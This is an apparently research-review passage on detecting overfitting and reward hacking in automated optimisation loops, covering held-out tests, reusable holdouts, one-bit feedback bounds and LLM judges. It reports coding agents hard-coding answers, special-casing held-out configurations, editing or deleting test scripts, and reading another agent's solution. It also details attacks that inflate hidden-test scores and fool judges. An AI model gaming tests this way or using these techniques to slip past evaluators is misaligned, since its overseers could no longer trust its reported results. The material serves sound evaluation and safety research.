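The descriptions of three cryptography tasks named the held-out configuration by mistake. One description specified the exact variant of a hash function, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate branch for that variant. Four programs passed the final check with a branch like this and are included in the 37 successes. Counting all four as failures would raise the failure rate to 38%.

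Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the disclosure and once without it. Four of the nine programs written with the disclosure had a dedicated branch for the held-out configuration, and all four branches disappeared when the disclosure was removed. The pass rates were similar, at seven of nine with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Most of the programs with a special branch didn't need it, because a general program would also have passed.

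The exception may be a task from lattice cryptography, where GPT-5.5's held-out gain was 2.31 with the disclosure and 0.68 without it. Gallego concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise. But this is a single pair of runs, and on the same task the other two models failed with the disclosure and passed without it. The experiment is good evidence that models write code for a check they have read about, but much weaker evidence of how much this inflates the results.

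### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) were less impressed with held-out tests in *EvilGenie*. Their benchmark gives coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder where cheating is easy, because the agent can read and edit the test cases and the script that runs them. The researchers hide 30% of each problem's tests, up to a maximum of ten, and flag any submission that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one. They compared this method with language-model judges that read the final code and with an automatic check for edited or deleted test files. People then reviewed the flagged submissions.

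The three agents, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, together made 435 submissions on the 145 problems with sound tests. The counts in the breakdown below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Human verdict | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Reward hack | 1 | 2 | 2 |
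| Heuristic or other misbehaviour | 8 | 3 | 25 |

A heuristic here is code that passes many tests without solving the problem, for example by always answering 0 when the input is large. The held-out tests raised nine alarms, of which five were correct. The other four flagged genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, each of which failed only one held-out test.

Nine suspect submissions passed every hidden test. Three were heuristics by Claude Code, which passed because the tests for that problem covered the possible inputs poorly. The other six came from Gemini, which had edited the test script once and deleted it five times (six, according to another passage in the paper), but whose solutions were all correct. In Gemini's cases, the file check detected real tampering that had not changed any result.

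The remaining nine problems had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one of several correct answers. The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of their 27 submissions to these problems, and 3 of those passed the held-out tests as well. Over all 154 problems, the held-out tests flagged 7 of the 14 reward hacks. Of the seven they missed, three had failed a visible test, so a loop that requires every visible test to pass would have rejected them anyway, and the other four passed all the visible and held-out tests.

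The best judges did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 caught all the known hacks by Codex and Claude Code and raised one false alarm. On the faulty problems, it missed two hacks and raised two false alarms, mostly in debatable cases. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers checked only a sample of the submissions that no method had flagged. Even so, Gabor and colleagues reasonably concluded that held-out tests added little to a good judge, though they still suggest them as an inexpensive first filter.

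Gallego's check flagged far more, and differences in design explain much of this. EvilGenie's hidden tests are a random sample from the same pool as the visible ones, so both sets miss whatever the pool doesn't cover. Gallego chose held-out configurations that differed from the measured ones. The exploits differed too. A table of hard-coded answers is obvious to anyone who reads the code, but one of Gallego's worst slowdowns came from an ordinary-looking multiplication routine. On the measured configurations, which needed 3 copies of the routine per thread, the program ran twice as fast as the original. On the held-out one, which needed 15, the copies overflowed the processor's fastest memory and the program ran at a third of the original's speed.

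Selection also affects how many exploits there are to find. EvilGenie's agents had ten minutes for each problem and often submitted genuine attempts that failed, so there were few successful exploits to detect. Gallego's loop, by contrast, kept whatever scored higher in each round.

The two results also measure different things. Gabor and colleagues checked their detectors against human verdicts, so they could count misses. Gallego's study defines a failure by the held-out result itself, so the 30% is the share of gains that did not carry over to one chosen configuration and cannot be used to estimate the check's sensitivity.

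### Two agents in the same loop

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop run on a real product, first without a held-out set and then with one. The task was to identify the Quran verses in an error-prone automatic transcript of a recitation and to divide the transcript by verse. The score is the sum of the error rates for identifying the verses, dividing the text and rejecting recordings that are not recitation, so lower is better. Each run started from an empty program, which scores 2. Claude Code (with Claude Opus 4.8) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) had three runs each, limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

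In the first study, the loop scored programs on all 258 recordings, and its failure reports included the correct verses. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments with an average score of 0.078, where lower is better. Codex ran 16 to 30 experiments and reached 0.007. Codex's final programs contained 19 to 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program mapped the garbled transcript of a single recording directly to its answer. Codex was only modestly ahead at the point where Claude Code stopped, and most of its lead came from later experiments.

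For the second study, the researchers made 151 recordings visible and held out 107. They also told both agents about the split, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised verse numbers disappeared, but because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is impossible to tell which was responsible.

| Run | Visible score | Held-out score | Held-out score without rejection errors |
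|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.098 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.066 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Codex 1 | 0.008 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 0.045 | 0.588 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

The average gap between held-out and visible scores was 0.231 for Codex and 0.052 for Claude Code, but almost all of the difference comes from one recording. The held-out set had only two recordings that were not recitation, so when the second Codex program wrongly accepted one of them, 0.5 was added to its score. Without that error, Codex's average gap falls to 0.065, so the larger gap is not strong evidence that Codex was still exploiting the score.

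On the rest of the task, Codex's programs did better on the held-out recordings than Claude Code's, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. The third Codex run had the best held-out score of the six, even though its held-out error was almost ten times its visible error. A rule that halted any run with a large gap between the two errors would have discarded the best program. The researchers put that program into production in place of a hand-built system that scored 0.760 on the same recordings.

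Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded two runs. A Codex run had found another agent's unfinished solution through a shared version-control database, and an early Claude Code run had the held-out file in its working directory. No instruction had forbidden the agents to look. Instead of adding one, the researchers removed the access by starting each later run in a fresh copy of the files, with no shared history and no held-out data on disk.

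### Separate benchmarks for climbing and checking

In August 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, whose design includes the barrier from the start and gives benchmarks three separate roles. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain small language models, each time to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful).

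Three to five hill-climbing benchmarks supplied the score for each fault. On each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is a perfect one. The loop maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Three capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, arithmetic and instruction following, served as a veto on methods that damaged the model. A held-out benchmark, stored under a user account that the agents could not read, tested whether the improvement carried over.

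For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. That success seems to depend on having several hill-climbing benchmarks. When the researchers scored agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model processes), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that weren't used for scoring, it widened the gap by 11.9% on the first and closed 2.0% of it on the second.

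They repeated this with three teams of agents, each optimizing for a different jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on its team's benchmark. On benchmarks the team had not seen, the winning methods' average change was within 0.03 of zero. Refusing harmless requests also raised scores on two of the three benchmarks, so a separate over-refusal check was needed to screen out methods that did this.

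The capability veto is coarse. With 200 or 300 questions per benchmark, it allows drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points.

Beating the untrained model is also a weak test after a long run of refinement. For two faults, Chen and colleagues ran a further audit in which another model conversed with the retrained one and graded its worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. Both methods beat the untrained model, so that comparison cannot show whether the second half of the refinement was worth running. They audited only four methods per fault, however, and do not claim to have found a plateau.

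### What makes a held-out case informative

To be useful, a held-out benchmark has to test the same mechanism as the visible ones on a different distribution of material, as Chen and colleagues require. They argue that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, and that fixing one need not fix the other. If the visible benchmarks tested the first problem and the held-out benchmark tested the second, a failure on the held-out benchmark would not show whether the model had improved on the first.

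Held-out cases must also differ from the measured ones in a way the model cannot guess. GPT-5.5's programs for two of Gallego's physics simulations had fast paths for grid widths that the loop measured, which were all powers of two. The held-out widths of 192 and 1,536 exposed this because they are not. Hiding the held-out value achieves little when the possible values form a short public list, as in encryption standards. In one of the reruns without disclosure, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the held-out digest width because that width appears in a published standard. That program happened to treat every width equally well, and its 20-fold gain was real.

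Changes in the data are harder to anticipate with a branch. The bucket-sorting programs were fast when points were spread evenly across the buckets, but the held-out data put about 38% of the points in one bucket. The gain from Opus 4.7's program fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which still passes under the 5% rule.

The held-out case should measure the quality the loop is optimising and leave room for that quality to improve. If Gallego had checked only whether the programs gave correct answers on the held-out configuration, the check would have flagged 2 of the 16.

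Pass-or-fail checks also need many tests to reliably catch a heuristic that is usually right. If a heuristic gives the wrong answer on 10% of inputs, and the hidden tests are drawn independently from the same distribution of inputs, it passes all m tests with probability 0.9ᵐ. It would go undetected 35% of the time with ten hidden tests, the most that EvilGenie used for any problem, and 4% of the time with 30.

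## What happens when a hidden test is used repeatedly

Most of the held-out tests described above ran once, after the search had ended. To stop a loop near the onset of exploitation, a team has to run them earlier and more often. If the team then keeps a candidate because it passed, or lets the loop continue because the hidden score was still rising, the hidden test becomes part of the selection rule. The loop can then exploit the test even if no agent ever sees its test cases.

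### How a hidden test loses its independence

A score on hidden cases is a fair estimate of quality only if the candidate does not depend on those cases. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*, a Google Research post, how machine-learning competitions break this condition. Competitors submit predictions for examples whose answers the organiser withholds, see their score on a public leaderboard, and adjust their models. After the first adjustment, the model depends on the hidden answers, so its leaderboard score can keep improving after the model itself has stopped getting better.

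*The reusable holdout*, the paper by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues behind that post, includes an experiment in which no real progress is possible. The researchers generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, and hid half of them. Nothing in the numbers predicts the label, so no classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new examples. A simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the visible half and used the hidden half only to confirm each correlation. The analyst then combined 500 of the confirmed numbers into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the hidden half.

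Repeated queries can inflate a score on a hidden test even if each query returns only one bit. Blum and Hardt (2015) describe such an attack in *The Ladder*. A competitor submits k random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that get at least half the answers right, and takes a majority vote among them on every case. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. The resulting list beats chance by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden cases. With 400 random lists and 4,000 cases, it would get about 57% right, but it would still get only half of new cases right.

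### Limiting what each answer reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which the analyst uses to check quantities against the hidden cases. For each quantity, it compares the average on the visible cases with the average on the hidden ones. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the visible average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise it returns the hidden average with random noise added. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points.

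The number of checks Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of hidden cases, as long as the number of failed checks stays below roughly the square of the number of hidden cases. The experiment used a lower threshold than the proof requires, so the guarantee does not cover it, but its success is evidence that the method works in practice.

The longer technical paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), adds a simpler argument. If all the answers so far fit into k bits, the analyst has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one next candidate, so a guarantee has to cover at most 2ᵏ candidates, however cleverly the analyst uses the answers.

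Blum and Hardt use this kind of counting in the Ladder, a scoring rule for competitions. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The published score's error grows no faster than (log k / n)^(1/3), up to a constant and a small logarithmic term in n, while the attack can make an ordinary leaderboard's error grow as √(k/n). Increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies √k by 10 but the cube root of log k by only 1.26.

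A keep-or-revert loop uses its score in much the same way, because it only checks whether a candidate beats the current best. Blum and Hardt suggest that this practice may explain why people who reuse a hidden test sometimes overfit so little. They found little overfitting in the 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating competition, even under the ordinary leaderboard.

### A ladder with one-bit answers

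*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) applies the idea to loops run by AI agents and reduces each answer to a single bit. The agent proposes a model, and the evaluator measures its error on the hidden cases. If the error is lower than the best so far, the evaluator records the model as the new best and answers "improved". Otherwise it answers "not improved". The loop ends after a set number of queries, T, or a set number of improvements, whichever comes first.

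The error bound comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. Fix the training data and the agent's random choices in advance. The agent's next proposal then depends only on the bits it has received, so every possible sequence of bits leads to a model that someone could in principle have written down before looking at the hidden cases. The first proposal always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. The model at the jth improvement therefore depends only on where the other j − 1 improvements fall among the remaining T − 1 queries. The number of ways to place them is

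N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

For a single model chosen without reference to the n hidden cases, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured error misses the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Multiplying by N_j covers every model that could appear at the jth improvement. Setting the product equal to an acceptable failure probability δ_j and solving for ε gives the margin:

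ε_j = √( ln(2N_j / δ_j) / (2n) ).

Bertran and colleagues allow 50 queries and seven improvements. The margins below are for 5,000 hidden cases and a total failure probability of 0.05, split equally among the seven improvements.

| Improvement | Ways to place it and the earlier ones | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
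| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The margin only doubles as the number of possible models grows 14-million-fold, because the formula takes the logarithm of that number. Exact accuracies would reveal far more, because an accuracy on 5,000 cases can take 5,001 different values. The same counting argument over 50 queries then gives a margin of more than 20 points.

Even the one-bit margins are wide for a loop that makes small gains. To prove that the seventh model is better than the first, a team must measure a difference of more than 2.4 + 4.7 = 7.1 points. Bertran and colleagues narrow the margins with a formula that takes into account that measured accuracy varies less by chance when it is close to 0% or 100%. For an image classifier with 94% measured accuracy, the formula reduces the margin from 4.7 points to 2.5 points below the measured value and 2.0 above.

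The guarantee holds only if the team sets both limits before the run, so extending a promising search beyond its fiftieth query invalidates the margins. The bits must also be the agent's only source of information about the hidden cases. That condition could fail if the agent uses a language model that saw those cases in a public dataset during training.

The margin covers only the luck of which cases ended up in the hidden set, not any bias in the judge that scores them.

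### How far one-bit answers can inflate a score

Gallego proves that one-bit answers can seriously undermine a hidden test when programs can recognise the cases. Suppose the cases fall into 12 equally common groups, and a program can tell which group it is working on. The attacker submits a program that does unusually well on group 1 and equally badly on group 2. Over all possible cases the two effects cancel, so its true quality is the same as that of a reference program. But a hidden test of 48 cases may contain five cases from group 1 and three from group 2. The attacker's program then beats the reference, and the attacker learns from the answer which group is larger in this test.

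The attacker can find the larger group in every pair with six comparisons, one per pair. The attacker then writes a program that does well on the larger groups and badly on the smaller ones, which raises its measured score without changing its true quality. If the program can shift its score by half the scale in either direction, Gallego's theorem guarantees that the attack in this example inflates the score by an average of at least 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. In simulations, the attack gained about 14 points.

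In general, the inflation can grow in proportion to √(k/n) for k bits of feedback and n test cases. Gallego also proves an upper limit that grows at the same rate, so no strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor. By the formula that fits the simulations, a deliberate attack using 50 answers about 5,000 cases would inflate a score by about 4 points, which is about the size of the ladder's margins.

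The attack compares each program with a fixed reference, while a keep-or-revert loop compares it with the current best. Gallego argues that this makes little difference in practice, because most loops report full scores and anyone who has the scores can work out every comparison. The ladder does not report full scores, and its limit of seven improvements would also end the run long before an attacker could collect 50 useful answers.

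### Little overfitting on eight datasets

Bertran and colleagues then measured how much agents overfit when nobody tells them to attack the test. They gave Claude Opus eight machine-learning tasks, including image classification, predicting incomes from census data, language modelling and training a reward model. They split each task's data into a training set, a hidden set that the loop queried repeatedly, and an untouched set used only for checking afterwards. The hidden sets contained 5,000 to 50,000 cases, or 5 million tokens for language modelling. The instructions were neutral and told the agent to try a range of approaches.

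With full scores as feedback, the agent worked for up to several hundred iterations on each task. Its scores on the hidden and untouched sets stayed close on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues then repeated the searches with one-bit answers, running each kind of feedback three times. On every task, the agents given one-bit answers did as well on the untouched set as those given full scores, or slightly better.

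This is probably because the agent was mostly choosing between quite different methods, whose effects were large enough to show up in yes-or-no feedback. One-bit feedback therefore seems to hinder the agent little, at least on tasks like these. But full scores also caused little overfitting, so the comparison does not show that one-bit feedback prevents it. The argument for restricting feedback still depends on the bound, which held by a wide margin. On the five classification tasks, the ladder's accuracy on the hidden test differed from its accuracy on untouched data by at most 1.9 points.

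Bertran and colleagues argue that good research strategies can be described briefly. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but its final method is usually a short list of familiar choices, such as a model type, an optimiser and a batch size. A method that can be described in a few words cannot contain much information about the particular hidden test cases. This hypothesis also suggests a way to detect overfitting.

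### Asking a fresh agent to reproduce the gain

The reproduction test uses three agents. The first, an explorer, runs the ordinary search. The second reads the explorer's logs and best program and writes a very short description of the method. The third gets only that description, the training data and some starter instructions, and cannot see the explorer's code or query the hidden set. If the third agent's model scores about as well as the explorer's on the hidden cases, the explorer's gain came from something the description could convey. If it scores much worse, the gain may have depended on details of the hidden set.

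In the ordinary runs, most gains survived. Bertran and colleagues tested 41 checkpoints, each marking a new best score for the explorer. Given a description of at most 32 tokens, the fresh agent came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of them. The three failures were on two image-classification tasks. Agents given a blank description only got about as far as the explorer's first attempt, so the descriptions did help.

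Bertran and colleagues had to provoke overfitting to see whether the test detects it. They told the explorers that their sole objective was to maximise the score on the hidden set, and gave them full access to the hidden cases and their answers. They also made several tasks easier to exploit. For one image task, they cut the hidden set from 5,000 cases to 200 and mislabelled 10% of the task's training and hidden cases. For another, they used 500 images, five from each of 100 classes. The explorers then trained on the hidden cases.

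These runs produced 102 checkpoints. At 38 of them, the score on the hidden set was more than 10% better than the score on the untouched set, which Bertran and colleagues counted as overfitting. The reproduction test, now with descriptions of up to 128 tokens, flagged all 38. It also flagged 6 of the other 64, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 91%.

The perfect sensitivity is weak evidence that subtler exploits would be detected. The explorers gained their advantage by training on data that the fresh agent did not have, and the fresh agent was told to ignore any mention of that data, so it had almost no way to reproduce the gain. The 102 checkpoints also come from a small number of runs on eight tasks, so they amount to fewer than 102 independent observations.

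Some of the six false alarms may come from the choice of thresholds. A checkpoint counted as overfitted if its hidden score was more than 10% better than its untouched score, but a reproduction counted as failed if it fell more than 5% short of the hidden score. A checkpoint with a 7% gap would not count as overfitted, but a fresh agent that exactly reproduced its true quality would still fail.

A more serious weakness of the reproduction test is that many exploits are easy to describe. A fresh agent told to "add a fast path for d = 2" could reproduce the inflated speed of Opus 4.7's cryptography program. Similarly, "praise your own answer" would reproduce the inflated score of a model trained against a judge that rewards self-praise. The test can detect a gain that depends on many details of the hidden cases, but it is much less suited to detecting a simple scoring flaw, because any agent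 that reads the description can exploit the flaw too.

### Why the GPU programs did worse

Bertran and colleagues and Gallego measured different kinds of failure, so the little overfitting found on eight datasets by the former is compatible with Gallego's finding that 30% of the gains on GPU programs did not carry over. Gallego used the held-out configuration only once, so repeated use cannot explain the 30%. Gallego's three visible configurations correspond to Bertran and colleagues' thousands of hidden cases, because each study used those cases to select candidates.

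Three configurations are too few to certify a score. Gallego calculates that a search of ten rounds with one-bit answers would need about 530 randomly drawn configurations to certify a score to within a tenth of its range. With three, the margin of error is wider than the entire range of possible scores. The loop also returned the speed and correctness for each configuration separately, so the model could see exactly where its gains came from. With that much feedback, the same precision would take about 67,000 configurations.

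The programs could also detect the configurations, as the one with the fast path for d = 2 did. An ordinary image classifier receives no label marking a picture as part of the test. It could in principle memorise particular pictures, but the agent never saw the hidden ones in the ordinary runs. When Bertran and colleagues gave the same kind of agent access to the hidden cases, it overfitted badly.

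The final checks also differed, because Bertran and colleagues' untouched set was a random sample from the same source as the hidden set, while Gallego's held-out configurations were of a different kind. If Bertran and colleagues had tested their image classifiers on photographs from a different camera, some gains might have disappeared without any misuse of the hidden set.

Teams can make test configurations harder to recognize by drawing them from a large range of values. Gallego proves that if each value is unlikely to come up, a program that gives special treatment to only a fixed number of named values can barely inflate its score. In one example, the program can name 128 values and the test has 2,048 cases. If the values come from a short public list that the program can cover completely, the inflation in simulations is about 14% of the most the program can shift its score on a single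 case. If they come from about 100,000 possible sizes, the inflation cannot exceed about 2%.

Drawing values from a large range stops the crudest special-casing, in which a program names individual values, but a program can still special-case part of the range. For example, it can treat grid sizes below 1,000 differently from larger ones without naming each size. In Gallego's simulations with 25,600 equally likely values, an attack that sorted the values into ranges gained almost 50 times as much as one that named them individually. A method that suits only part of the range can therefore still score too well.

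### Separate scores for the inner and outer loops

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system built by Weco AI that improves research agents using two loops with different scores. Each loop can exploit its own score. In the inner loop, a research agent works on a task such as training a model, sees its public score after every attempt, and then returns one solution. The outer loop rewrites the agent's code, grades the agent's solutions on private data, and keeps the rewrite only if the average grade across many tasks rises. The agent never sees the private grades, so it cannot tune its solutions to them.

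In one eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The private grade affected which rewrites it kept. Across three runs, about a quarter of the working rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on public scores would have accepted them. Some of those rejections may still have been mistakes, because the private grade also varies from run to run.

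The separation protects the private grade only from the inner loop. The outer loop receives the grade as a number after every rewrite and uses it to choose the next agent, so after 99 rewrites the grade is no longer an independent test of the chosen agent. Weco AI therefore compared the agents on four outside benchmarks that were not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the company's human-designed agent on all four.

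The researchers also measured reward hacking on GPU programming, which was not among the selection tasks. Each agent optimised small programs for speed in isolation, and the researchers then used those programs in training a real model. They counted a result as hacking if the program ran more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup. They applied this test to 38 combinations of program and model.

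The original agent hacked in 55% of the combinations, the agent accepted at step 47 in 39%, and the final agent, accepted at step 85, in 32%. The human-designed agent hacked in 39%. The final agent therefore hacked in nine fewer combinations than the original and only three fewer than the human-designed agent. Some of the counted cases may also have innocent explanations, as two of Gallego's did.

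The researchers did not run a version of the outer loop that selected on public scores, so it is unclear how much the separate scores contributed to the decline. Every code-writing prompt the final agent used also included a reminder that a private test would decide the score and that the model should prefer solutions that generalise. That reminder could have reduced hacking by itself.

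## Judges outside the loop

Hidden cases help only if something can score them correctly, and a loop that edits essays or legal advice often has only a language model to grade the results. A team can check whether a second judge that takes no part in the search also rates the work as improved.

The value of agreement between two judges depends on what they share. The second judge can work in a separate context, reading the finished output but none of the conversation that produced it. It can be a different model, with different training. Or it can have access to facts the first judge lacks, such as how many customers signed up after a change to a web page. A judge can have any one of these forms of independence without the others.

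### A separate context

Pan, He and colleagues studied the effect of context in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) by having language models edit 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of a model graded the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 in both roles and then with GPT-4. Three people graded each version using the same rubric as the model judge, and nobody graded two versions from the same run. An "offline" copy of the model also graded single essays without seeing the dialogue.

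With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's levelled off. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. It used the same model and rubric as the judge in the loop, so the dialogue probably caused most of the inflation. The judge in the loop and the human graders both gave steadily higher scores for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth, detail and style soon flattened or fell.

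Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see. The judge's scores diverged from the human ones when judge and writer saw the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant. Whether the roles share the same history therefore seems to matter more than how long it is, although with only 23 essays per setting, a small gap could easily have gone undetected. GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the human scores for its essays were still rising at the end.

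Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with human graders and current models. The nearest test is Kim (2026), *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted images of tables into HTML, then revised each result seven times using feedback from a judge running on the same model. In place of human graders, Kim used a formula that measures similarity to the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. Average similarity fell from 0.792 to 0.772 on 476 financial tables and hardly changed on 272 tables from mixed documents.

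Quality dropped by the same amount when Kim reran the loop on 99 tables without the judge's advice, so the rewriting itself caused the drop. The judge did not detect it, even though it saw only the image and the latest version and had no long dialogue to mislead it. For the financial tables, picking the best of the eight versions each time would have gained 0.019 over the first version. Picking by the judge's score lost between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on how Kim broke ties, and picking at random lost 0.014. Judges from the GPT and Claude families, which Kim tried on fewer tables, did not reliably beat a random pick either.

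A fresh context may not help much with finding errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and asked the same model to find them. It found 27% in a fresh session and 28% in the session that had produced the work. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but the difference was not statistically significant on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. A second review in the original session did worse than either. An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions over a single self-review, but the advantage disappeared when Song excluded a run whose records could not be verified.

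The context can also bias a judge in either direction. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when the prompt presents it as their own, especially if they have just generated it. A failing score from an earlier attempt can make a judge harsher. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues asked eight models to grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a random score below 4 from a supposed earlier attempt. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with these prompts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14.

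In a refinement loop, this bias would cause false stops. A candidate that failed once would be less likely to pass after a real improvement, because the judge's prompt would still include the old score. In a follow-up on one model and one task, warning the judge to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the effect, so it is safer to leave old scores out of the prompt.

### A different model

A fresh copy of the same model has the same blind spots as the original. It may also be biased, since *Play Favorites* (2025) found that some judges overrate both their own outputs and those of models from the same family. A judge from another developer should reduce this bias, but it may not help with errors that a loop has already learned to exploit.

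Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with a small Qwen model that answered school maths problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning before it answered. Zhou then showed the answers to judges that had played no part in the training.

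| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge in the loop | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of three families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge became easier to fool, including those from other families. These figures come from the most favourable of three runs. Averaged over all three, the panel accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training. When the panel itself was the training reward, it accepted 73%, and a fourth judge that Zhou had kept out of the training accepted 85%, up from 56%.

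A short calculation shows which loops are most exposed. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers it rejects. The judge's pass rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − a)f − am,

which can never be more than 1 − a. At an accuracy of 20%, the limit is 80 percentage points, and the actual gap reached 74. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 9 points. A loop that works near the limit of its model's ability therefore gives a judge far more wrong answers to overrate.

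Zhou made the original judge reliable by requiring it to write down its own answer before making any comparison. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. When it was only told to rework each problem and compare the results, it still accepted 72%, apparently because the answer in front of it influenced its working. But the method works only if the judge can do the task and there is a definite answer to compare. On programming problems, a judge too weak to solve most of them became slightly less reliable when it had to write its own answer first.

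### Panels and ensembles

Panels of judges have a weakness even when no loop is trying to fool them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had each labelled. If k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

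independent judges. On the main dataset r was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Kohli's panel barely beat its best member on the main dataset, with 72.0% accuracy against 71.8%, and lost to its best member by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two other datasets. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, since a team can identify its best judge only by checking all nine against human labels. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, reports a better result. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed every individual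 judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that shared errors persisted across model families, prompt styles and training seeds.

A panel is therefore worth having, but most of its value comes from the first few members. In Kohli's data, five judges provided 90% of the independence that all nine did. Unanimity is also weaker evidence inside a loop than in these tests, which used fixed items, because a loop searches for outputs that its judges will approve.

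Ensembles of reward models looked more promising in 2023. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and tried three ways of combining their scores. One took the average and another the lowest score. The last subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

score = average − λ × variance,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 draws, the gold score never fell when they used the lowest score or the penalised one. It did fall with the plain average when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced the fall in the gold score but removed it only in combination with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

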